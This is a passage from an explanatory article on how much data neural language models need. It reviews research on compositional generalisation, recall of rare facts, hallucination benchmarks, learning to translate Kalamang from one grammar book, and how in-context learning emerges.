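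| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, familiar structures with words in new roles | 93.9% | 99.1% |

However, the meta-trained network got every example wrong on SCAN's length test and on new sentence structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method does not automatically extend to kinds of generalisation the network has not been trained on.

These results show that standard networks can combine words systematically, but not that they need little data overall. The network learned a new language from 14 examples only after practising on 100,000 other languages, much as a language model can pick up a task from a prompt only after extensive pretraining. Lake and Baroni did not suggest that children learn this way.

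### A learned bias towards simple grammars

McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used meta-learning to reduce the amount of language data a network needs. Their paper, *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, a pattern that resembles "under the vase on the table in the library".

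McCoy and Griffiths began with a program that generates formal languages at random, favouring those with short descriptions. In each round of meta-learning, they copied a recurrent network, trained the copy on strings from one language and tested it on other strings from that language. They then adjusted the original network's starting parameters so that its next copy would learn faster. The final network still learned from examples in the usual way, but started from parameters suited to simple grammars.

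The researchers tested the meta-trained network on 56 formal languages that it had not seen. A network with the same design but ordinary random starting values needed about ten times as many examples to reach the same score. The meta-trained network performed almost as well as a Bayesian learner, a program that searches explicitly for the most probable rule. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

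Next, they trained the network on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. It did better than a standard network on recursion, where phrases nest inside phrases, and on priming, the tendency to expect a sentence structure again soon after seeing it.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much the network had learned. Its training on each language stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the examples, and when Well and colleagues let it run longer, its predictions for new strings often became worse. The score also counted only the 25 most frequent strings in each language, many of which had been in the training set. They also tested one of the published networks on strings made of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to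 16 As, the network ended strings in the right place for up to 38 As, but ended longer ones too early. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any number of As. When the strings also ended with an equal number of Cs, more data helped the network considerably, but it still failed beyond 82 As.

This criticism weakens the claim that the network had acquired a preference for rules like the Bayesian learner's. The tenfold saving on common strings still holds, because both networks were given the same test. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) offer another explanation of such savings in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*: meta-learning gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters. They found that practice on a single well-chosen formal language could help as much as practice on 5,000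 languages.

### Failures on more realistic sentences

SCAN is a very artificial language. Its commands have no irregular verbs, idioms or ambiguous words, and a network can often produce the right actions without relying much on the actions it has already produced. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued for this reason that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. If the "jump" test is hard because SCAN has only a handful of verbs, the result may not apply to English, which has thousands.

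Networks have failed in similar ways on more realistic sentences, though. Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020) tests them on ordinary English. Given "A hedgehog ate the cake", for example, the network must produce a formula that identifies the eating as the event, the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as what was eaten. Of the test's 21 kinds of new combination, 18 put a familiar word in a new role and three use a new structure. Networks scored 96 to 99 percent on familiar kinds of sentence but only 16 to 35 percent on the new combinations. Researchers still cite this result, for instance in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026).

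COGS also has weaknesses. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that trivial details of the formulas greatly affected scores. In one of the structural tests, networks see phrases such as "the cake on the plate" only as objects in training and must then interpret them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Transformers scored zero, but adding filler words such as "um" and moving some phrases to the front of the sentence raised the score to 20.5 percent.

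Moisio and colleagues used this test to separate the effect of the amount of training text from the effect of its variety. They rewrote COGS with a slightly different output format and added new kinds of phrase to the training sentences, but never included the combination used in the test. Each row from the third onwards also includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Training set | Accuracy |
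|---|---|
| COGS in the new format | 2.1% |
| The same, with 60% more sentences of the same kinds | 1.7% |
| With phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| With such phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| With adjectives | 26.0% |
| With relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| With plurals | 69.3% |
| With more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| With two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

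Scores varied widely between runs, by around 18 points at the relative-clause stage, but the overall rise is much too large to be chance. Adding verb tenses, which introduce no new kind of noun phrase, made little difference, and adding more sentences of the same kinds made none. Marcus was right that more data alone would not fix the failure, but a wider range of examples did, without any rules or symbols built into the network.

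Natural text has this variety, and larger collections usually have more. Moisio and colleagues expect the gap between new words and new structures to be insignificant for networks trained on real text, and cite work in which pretrained models had no trouble with the pizza sentences. They do not claim that enough variety would make networks perfectly systematic. On SLOG, a harder benchmark related to COGS, their changes raised average accuracy from 27.7 to only 47.7 percent.

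Pretrained models still do poorly on some tests of new combinations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. The models scored 81 and 82 percent on COGS. If the 21 kinds of combination in COGS count equally, a model could score 86 percent without solving any of the structural ones. On SCAN's "turn left" test the models scored 69 and 78 percent, while Lake and Baroni's tiny network scored 90 percent. On the length test they scored only 12 and 18 percent.

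Fu and Liu then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and a program rewards the good ones. This raised the best score on the length test to 23 percent and on COGS to 84 percent. Even when the model had ten attempts at each command and any correct answer counted, accuracy on the length test stayed near 24 percent. Least-to-most prompting had already solved SCAN in 2022 by having a model work through each command in short steps. The low scores therefore probably come more from having to produce a long answer all at once than from a lack of training text.

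## Answering questions about facts that are rarely written down

A shortage of data should be easier to see in questions about facts than in translation or SCAN. SCAN's commands follow rules, so a network that has learned "walk twice" and "jump" could work out "jump twice". It can't work out the city where Dante was born from a rule, so somebody has to write the fact down and the training text has to include it. Researchers can also measure the shortage directly by searching the training text for each fact.

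### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched five collections of text, four of them scraped wholly or partly from the web and the fifth taken from Wikipedia. They tested models whose training text is public, mainly BLOOM, a family with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, with up to 20 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard sets of factual questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the count worked like this:

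1. A program tags the people, places and things named in every training document.
2. It tags the question and its accepted answers in the same way, and picks out the main item in each, here Dante and Florence.
3. It counts the documents that mention both.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the team read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33 percent of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Counting the documents that mention a question's two items together is a rough measure, but simpler counts were worse. Among questions whose two items appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them was unrelated to accuracy.

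The models answered from memory, with four sample questions and answers in the prompt to show the format. As the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model on TriviaQA rose from 25 percent to more than 55 percent. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues tested whether having fewer relevant documents itself lowers accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They then sampled 100 questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions, about 30 percent of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many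 relevant documents. On questions that had few, the two models differed little, because the first model had also done badly. The second model also trained for fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that could hardly explain a loss concentrated on the well-documented questions.

Adding more text of the same sort seemed likely to improve accuracy only slowly. If accuracy rose evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000 documents, a collection five times as large would add about seven points. A different collection also seemed unlikely to fill the gaps, since facts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others. The rank correlations between the collections' document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

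Making models larger looked like an even slower way to improve. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same amount each time its size increased tenfold. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line and estimated that BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match people or a strong specialised system, although their introduction gives a quadrillion, or 10^15. The larger figure is more than five million times the size of the biggest model on the line. The target was also hard, because the model had to answer rare questions from memory, while the people could read a passage containing the answer and the specialised system could look up text.

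### Exposures and storage

Storing facts does not seem to require anything like that size. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a network can store by training it on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly what there was to learn. One of these people is Anya Briar Forger, who was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A program chose each detail at random from a fixed list, except the place of work, which was determined by the employer.

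They counted the information in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A birth city chosen from 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. The birth date takes 16 bits, and the university, subject and employer bring the total to about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

After training on each fact 1,000 times, in any wording, networks of many sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter, so Forger's details took up the equivalent of 23 parameters. After training on each fact 100 times, networks based on GPT-2 could store only 1 bit per parameter. The networks could answer questions about the facts they had learned. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which is more than Allen-Zhu and Li estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

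These figures describe networks filled to capacity. A network with spare capacity can presumably learn a fact from fewer exposures, which would help explain why larger BLOOM models did better on rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. A trillion parameters is a millionth of the size extrapolated for BLOOM. BLOOM was probably limited less by its capacity than by how few times each rare fact appeared in its training data.

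Seeing a fact once does little because each step of training shifts the parameters only slightly, and later steps on other text can shift them away again. Unrelated text can interfere badly. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the network stored a twentieth of what it had stored without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk, by a factor of 1.3. The web contains a great deal of junk, so a network may retain little of a fact that appears there a hundred times.

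Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography cut the loss in stored knowledge at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold, without adding any facts. The network learned from the training text alone to store more of what followed the token. An address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a web page could have the same effect. Network design also mattered somewhat for moderately rare facts. At 100 exposures, the older GPT-2 design stored 1.3 times as much as the designs used in the Llama and Mistral models, but at 1,000 the gap had closed.

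### Facts learned in only one direction

A language model that repeatedly sees a fact stated in one order may not learn to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description for others. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the models were given the second half of a statement and asked for the first, they were no more likely to produce the right words than random ones. For example, a model could learn what Barrington had directed but be unable to name the film's director.

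Next-word prediction helps explain this failure. The Barrington sentence trains the network to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title. More copies of the sentence would only add training in the same direction. That fits Marcus's claim that more data of the same kind would not fix deep learning's failures, although a sentence with the title first would train the other direction and is hardly a different kind of data.

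The web usually states famous facts in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the tendency of a few items to account for most occurrences while most items appear rarely. They trained on every text twice, once normally and once backwards, with names kept whole. The Barrington sentence would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington", so the network has to predict the name from the title. This method did far better than ordinary training on reversal tasks when both used the same amount of computing, and better on standard tasks when both used the same amount of original text.

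Changing what the network has to predict can have a similar effect. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80 percent and Llama scored 0. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. Much of the reversal curse therefore comes from how engineers train most language models, and they can reduce it without finding more facts.

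### Looking the fact up

A model can answer a question about a fact it didn't learn in training if the system can look the fact up. In retrieval, a search program finds passages in a collection of documents that match the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. This requires no further training, and one good document can be enough.

Kandpal and colleagues tried this in two ways with the GPT-Neo models. First they gave the models the right 300 words of Wikipedia for each question, so no search was needed. Accuracy rose dramatically, most of all for rare facts. The models even did better on questions with few relevant documents than on questions with many, reversing the usual pattern. People reading the same kind of passage showed the same trend. The team suggests this is because questions about obscure things tend to be simple and Wikipedia articles about them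 are short.

Then they used a real search program, BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. They put the three highest-ranked paragraphs into the prompt. The models did better than they had from memory at every document count, again with the largest gains on rare facts. Their accuracy on those facts was no longer low, though the search was still somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact.

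Retrieval should also avoid the reversal curse, since a search for "A Journey Through Time" would find the sentence about Barrington whatever its word order. The fact must still be written down somewhere the search can reach, but one document is enough, instead of hundreds or thousands. Rare facts therefore seem unlikely to be a lasting limit on deep learning systems that can search, though they still limit what a model can remember without searching.

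### Rewording a small set of documents

Some users want a model to permanently learn a small collection of documents, such as a company's manuals. Training on the documents alone shows the model each fact too few times. *Synthetic continued pretraining*, a 2024 paper, describes using a language model to write many new texts about the same material and then training on those texts.

The main experiment in *Synthetic continued pretraining* began with 1.3 million tokens of text from QuALITY, a reading test. A program called EntiGraph listed the people, places and ideas in each document, then used GPT-4 to write about how they were connected. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount. After training on this text, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered questions about the documents without access to them. Each doubling of the synthetic text added about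 the same number of points to its accuracy.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training eventually gave 80 percent of the improvement that came from having the documents available when answering. Plain paraphrasing did much worse, and further batches of paraphrases soon helped less because they lacked variety. Variety also mattered more than volume in Moisio and colleagues' work on COGS.

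Rewording increases the number of exposures to a fact without adding new facts, so it addresses the problem that Allen-Zhu and Li identified. But it takes a lot of computing for a small collection and needs a capable model to do the writing. Whether synthetic text can also add to the supply of text for general pretraining is a separate question.

### Factual recall and guessing in late 2026

Models now remember many more facts than BLOOM did, though they still miss a large share of difficult ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It reports three numbers:

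- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or none.
- The net score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported an accuracy of 58 percent and a hallucination rate of 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Out of 100 questions, the model would get 58 right and about 5 wrong, which is 11 percent of the remaining 42. The table compares it with three other models. The numbers of wrong answers and the two figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

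| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22 | 46 |

The hallucination rate measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer, not how many questions it answers correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers of these four models and also guessed the most. Gemini 4 Argon reached the same net score with 20 fewer right answers per hundred questions, because it declined nearly every question it could not answer. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. The rate leaves out every question the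 model got right, so it is not the percentage of its answers that were wrong.

Scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test first appeared, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13. The best accuracy in an early table from Artificial Analysis was 56 percent. The current version is harder because the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. The test does not measure how often each fact appears in training text, so it cannot show whether the steep curve that Kandpal and colleagues found has flattened.

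Models sometimes answer wrongly about facts they have stored. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel, who found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. When the models reasoned for longer, they recovered up to 65 percent of the facts they could not recall directly. More training text is the wrong remedy for these failures, though it may still be the right one for the hardest facts, since reasoning cannot recover something a model never stored.

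### Whether people are a fair comparison

People forget most of what they read and never encounter most rare facts. Hardly anyone could answer from memory 68 percent of a set of difficult questions on subjects ranging from law to software, though a specialist might beat the models in one field. Leading models can almost certainly answer questions about a wider range of facts than any one person can.

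The human raters in Kandpal and colleagues' study had the text in front of them. Their scores show that questions about rare facts are easy to answer with the right passage, which is also true of models, so the scores cannot settle the matter.

People may well remember more than models do from a single encounter with a fact. Someone who hears once where a new colleague was born may remember it for years, without hearing it repeated in different words. But people tend to remember what matters to them, so a colleague's birthplace is an easier test than the birthplaces of 20 million strangers. A fairer comparison would show people and models the same unfamiliar documents once, then question both some weeks later without the documents.

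## Translating Kalamang from one grammar book

One well-known experiment gave a person and several language models the same unfamiliar document, a grammar of Kalamang, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. Both the person and the models could consult the grammar while they worked. The experiment tests the claim that a pretrained model can learn something new from very little data, as a person can, even though its pretraining may have taken trillions of tokens. That claim is probably the strongest reply to the objection that deep learning needs too much data.

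### GPT-3 and learning from a few examples

That reply goes back to GPT-3. Until 2020, engineers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model for each task on thousands of examples or more. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) noted that people rarely need so many examples and can, for instance, say whether a sentence describes something happy or sad just from being asked. They tested whether GPT-3 could also manage with few or no examples, through in-context learning. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt usually contained 10 to 100.

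On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with a few. The last score matched or beat every fine-tuned model that also answered from memory. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 out of 100. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had scored 55. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after seeing one definition, which is close to what Marcus had asked for with "schmister". It still did poorly on some tests, including one that required judging whether a sentence follows from another.

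The examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's TriviaQA score by only seven points, so the model must have learned most of the answers in pretraining. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it learned in pretraining. The web has many quizzes and French translations, so a clearer test needed something that pretraining had not covered.

### A language with almost no text online

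Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, according to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, and no widely spoken language is closely related to it. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang, with the community's permission, for a test called Machine Translation from One Book. They supplied a word list, about 400 translated sentences, and a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, a member of the team. The grammar contains over a thousand more translated sentences.

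Tanzer also took the test. He read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, with access to the materials and the internet. All the models scored lower than he did, and Anthropic's Claude 2 came closest.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports English-to-Kalamang scores in chrF, a variant of chrF++ that compares only runs of letters. A 2023 model scored 45.8 and Tanzer scored 57.0. The 2023 models could not read the whole book at once, so the researchers had to select passages for the prompt. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could read up to a million tokens, enough for the entire grammar, and scored 59.1.

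Gemini's lead over Tanzer, a diligent beginner, is too small to mean much, so it is fair to call their results level. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, and Shaw and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about 3 points for GPT-4.1's score on Kalamang. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) adds that the sentences were short and easy, and that Tanzer may have learned from them as he went. In Google's human evaluation, Tanzer rated both the model's translations and his own, though he was not fluent.

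### Example sentences and explanations

Aycock and colleagues wanted to know what the models were learning from. A grammar book explains how the language works and gives example sentences with translations, usually with a word-by-word analysis. The analysis of the Kalamang for "The dog ate the fish", for instance, splits *sor=at* into the word for "fish" and an ending that marks it as the object. The researchers separated the examples, along with translated words and phrases, from the explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. The scores below are in chrF++, so they are not comparable with the chrF scores above.

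| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's sentences, the word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

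The explanations make up four-fifths of the book, but adding them to the examples did not improve translation into English. They seemed to improve translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, though this gain shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the example sentences and their analyses more neatly.

The explanations did help when Gemini was given nothing else, presumably because they quote Kalamang words in passing rather than because Gemini learned from the rules. Aycock and colleagues found that a prompt's score depended closely on how many of the words in the test sentences it contained. The most efficient prompt contained five example sentences for each word to be translated, chosen for their similarity. It averaged 800 tokens and scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, higher than the whole book.

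Results for two better-known languages were similar. For translation into Guarani, Gemini scored 26.6 with no material, 25.8 with the examples from a grammar book and 22.2 with the whole book. A long explanation may make the useful sentences harder to find. In Shaw and colleagues' Kalamang test, GPT-4.1 also gained little from explanations, scoring 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 with the grammar added.

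The researchers also fine-tuned a small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's No Language Left Behind translation system on about 1,200 sentences from the Kalamang book. After an hour of training on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but nearly 6 points lower than Gemini when translating into English. Much of the apparent learning from a textbook was therefore learning from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), as translation systems have long done. Because the models were already pretrained, they needed far fewer of these sentences.

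This partly supports Marcus, who wrote that deep learning could not learn an abstraction from a verbal definition. Models can use the definition of a word, but Gemini made little use of several hundred pages of grammar rules when translating. Grammar helped it more in the form of a long, standardised list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English, such as their word order. Combined with the book's examples, this list was the best prompt overall for telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

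### A linguist with the same book

People might do much better with explanations. Shaw and colleagues tested this with Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in and around Nigeria but little digital text. They scanned a printed grammar of more than 300,000 tokens and extracted 2,001 sentence pairs from it. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri then translated 102 English sentences using the grammar and a dictionary, and GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences.

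Native speakers translated all the results back into English. An English speaker then compared each version with a native speaker's and judged which was closer to the original meaning. A score of 50 percent in the last column would mean that the version was as accurate as a native speaker's.

| Translator and materials | chrF | Preferred to the native speaker's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with dictionary and whole grammar | 17.7 | 11% |
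| GPT-4.1 with dictionary and sentence pairs | 19.2 | 14% |
| Linguist with dictionary and whole grammar | 19.3 | 13% |

The differences in the last column are within the margin of error, and only one linguist took part. By chrF, the linguist did clearly better than GPT-4.1 with the same grammar, but only by 1.6 points, and GPT-4.1 did as well as the linguist when it had sentence pairs instead. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a trained person gets much more out of a grammar book than a model does, at least for translation. Explanations may be a poor basis for translating, for people as well as models. Aycock and colleagues point out that linguists write such grammars to describe a language, not to teach it.

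All three scores are very low, and the Kalamang result had made the method look better than it is. The Kanuri sentences were long and realistic, with subjects such as safety gear for a grass cutter. GPT-4.1 scored only 19.2 on them, compared with 32.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook. One sentence advised staying away from a person shouting in a public place, and the machine translated it as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

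### Training models to use a dictionary and a grammar

If models don't make full use of a prompt, engineers might train them to use it better. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues trained small open models to do this in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026). Each prompt contained a sentence to translate, two dictionary entries for each of its words, a few sentence pairs and, where available, two passages from a grammar. The model wrote out its reasoning before translating, and the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, using each translation's chrF score as the reward. The training languages were four varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, and seven little-documented languages from around the world.

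The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the reference translations. These are the chrF scores for a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Romansh varieties used in training | Into Kalamang | Into five new languages, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 34.1 | 25.6 | 18.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.2 | 28.6 | 9.2 |
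| Reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 34.6 | 26.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored highest on the languages it covered, but it halved the average score on new ones, apparently because the model had stopped relying on its prompt. Reinforcement learning improved translation into Kalamang by 9 points without using any Kalamang in training. This resembles Lake and Baroni's meta-learning, in which practice on many small languages prepared a network for others. The new languages were left out of this stage of training, but pretraining may have included some of them, such as Wolof and Guarani, which have text online.

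The grammar passages again contributed least. When one kind of material was left out at a time, the score for translating into Kalamang fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the sentence pairs and 1.5 without the grammar. Šnajdr and colleagues cite a similar finding for Manchu, where a dictionary helped but grammar had no noticeable benefit.

Invented languages give researchers more control over what a model already knows. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) used a cipher to create artificial languages whose words would be new to the models. According to Šnajdr and colleagues, the models learned something from grammatical descriptions, and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning helped greatly, but complex grammar remained difficult. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*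 (2026) describes a test with artificial languages whose complete rules fit in the prompt. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammar and the sentences grew. The models' most common errors were choosing the wrong word, making one up or leaving one untranslated.

### How much comes from languages the model already knows

*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 21 existing invented languages. Some, such as Interlingua, borrow their words from natural languages. A reader of English or Spanish can guess at the meaning of Interlingua's "Tote le esseres human nasce libere" ("All human beings are born free"). Others, such as Kotava, use words invented from scratch. When translating into English, the ten open models averaged 35.2 chrF++ on the languages with borrowed words, but only 14.5 on those with invented words.

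These languages all have some text online, so the test measures earlier exposure as well as learning. When Jeong and colleagues added dictionary entries to the prompt, one Qwen model gained 9.8 points on the made-up vocabularies and 5.1 on the borrowed ones. They also fine-tuned this model on each of eight invented languages. It improved steadily from the start on languages with borrowed words, but hardly improved on those with made-up words for the first 16,000 training tokens, then improved steeply. The amount of text a model needs to learn a new language therefore depends heavily on whether it has already learned a similar one.

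Linguistics olympiad puzzles, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences, suggest the same. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) analysed results on 629 problems in 41 low-resource languages. Models did poorly overall, but better when the grammatical features also occur in English. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 did well mainly on languages with a lot of text, such as Italian and Turkish, and may not have needed the clues. Both papers predate the current models, which may well do better.

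Splitting words into their meaningful parts beforehand also helped with the olympiad problems, so some of the difficulty came from how the models divide words into tokens.

### The text needed before a prompt can teach

A network with random parameters cannot learn from a prompt, and pretraining on a small amount of text may not be enough to make this possible. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train models on at most 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers hoped to replace fine-tuning with prompting in their tests, because prompting takes less computing. They concluded that the models had trained on too little data for robust in-context learning to emerge, and went back to fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples per task.

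They pointed to an explanation from Anthropic. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a mechanism that continues patterns found earlier in the same text. It has two steps:

1. One part of the network attaches to each token a record of the token before it.
2. Another part, the induction head, uses those records to find what followed the current token last time, and makes it more probable now.

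In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley", so a network with induction heads predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". This improves its predictions until the first mention of Mrs Potter, where it makes the prediction worse.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models of many sizes, the difference was under 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start. Induction heads formed during the same period. When the researchers disabled these heads in small networks built only from attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. For large models, their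 only evidence was that the two changes happened at the same time, which could have another cause.

Five billion tokens is a small part of a modern training run, but several times the upper estimate of how many words a child encounters by age 13. BabyLM entrants could train on their 100 million words up to ten times, but the resulting one billion words still fell short of the window.

The window depends partly on the network's design, however. In-context learning appeared earlier when Olsson and colleagues made a small change that let each attention head combine information from neighbouring tokens. It even appeared in single-layer networks, which normally never develop it. Lake and Baroni's small meta-trained network also learned from examples in its prompt without training on any ordinary text, though it could do nothing else. The need for billions of tokens therefore comes partly from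 the standard design and from training on ordinary text, which rarely requires a model to learn a new language from its prompt.

Translating Kalamang also takes much more than continuing a pattern. Brown and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the examples in a prompt, so the ability to learn from a prompt kept improving in ways that Olsson and colleagues' measure does not show. Nobody has established how much pretraining the Kalamang result required.

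### Whether one book counts as sample efficiency

How much data Gemini needed to translate Kalamang depends on whether its pretraining data is counted. After pretraining, it needed about 113,000 tokens of Kalamang material, roughly the length of a novel, to produce recognisable translations. In 2017, Koehn and Knowles's neural system, which started from random parameters, learned almost nothing useful from 400,000 words of English and their Spanish translations. If pretraining data is left out, pretrained models are very sample-efficient. They do save data, because developers pretrain a model once and can then use it for any number of languages.

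If pretraining counts, the model did not learn to translate Kalamang from a small amount of data. Tanzer also drew on earlier learning, since he had a lifetime of experience with English and could read a technical grammar. A fair comparison includes everything he had heard and read and everything the model had trained on, and by that measure he needed far less data. The book is also unusually good data, because Visser had already worked out which words matter and matched them with English, while Kalamang children have to learn from the speech around them.

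The Kalamang test therefore weakens the claim that deep learning fails wherever data are scarce, at least for simple sentences. It does not show that models need as little language as people do. Showing that would require giving the grammar book to a model pretrained on no more words than a person hears or reads. The BabyLM organisers' experience suggests that such a model, built and trained in the usual way, could not use the book.

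## Learning English grammar from as many words as a child hears

Models trained on no more words than a child hears learn little from a prompt, but they learn a good deal of English grammar. Grammar is also a fairer basis for comparing models with people than rare facts are, because nearly all children master it within a few years from a roughly known amount of language.

### Testing grammar with minimal pairs

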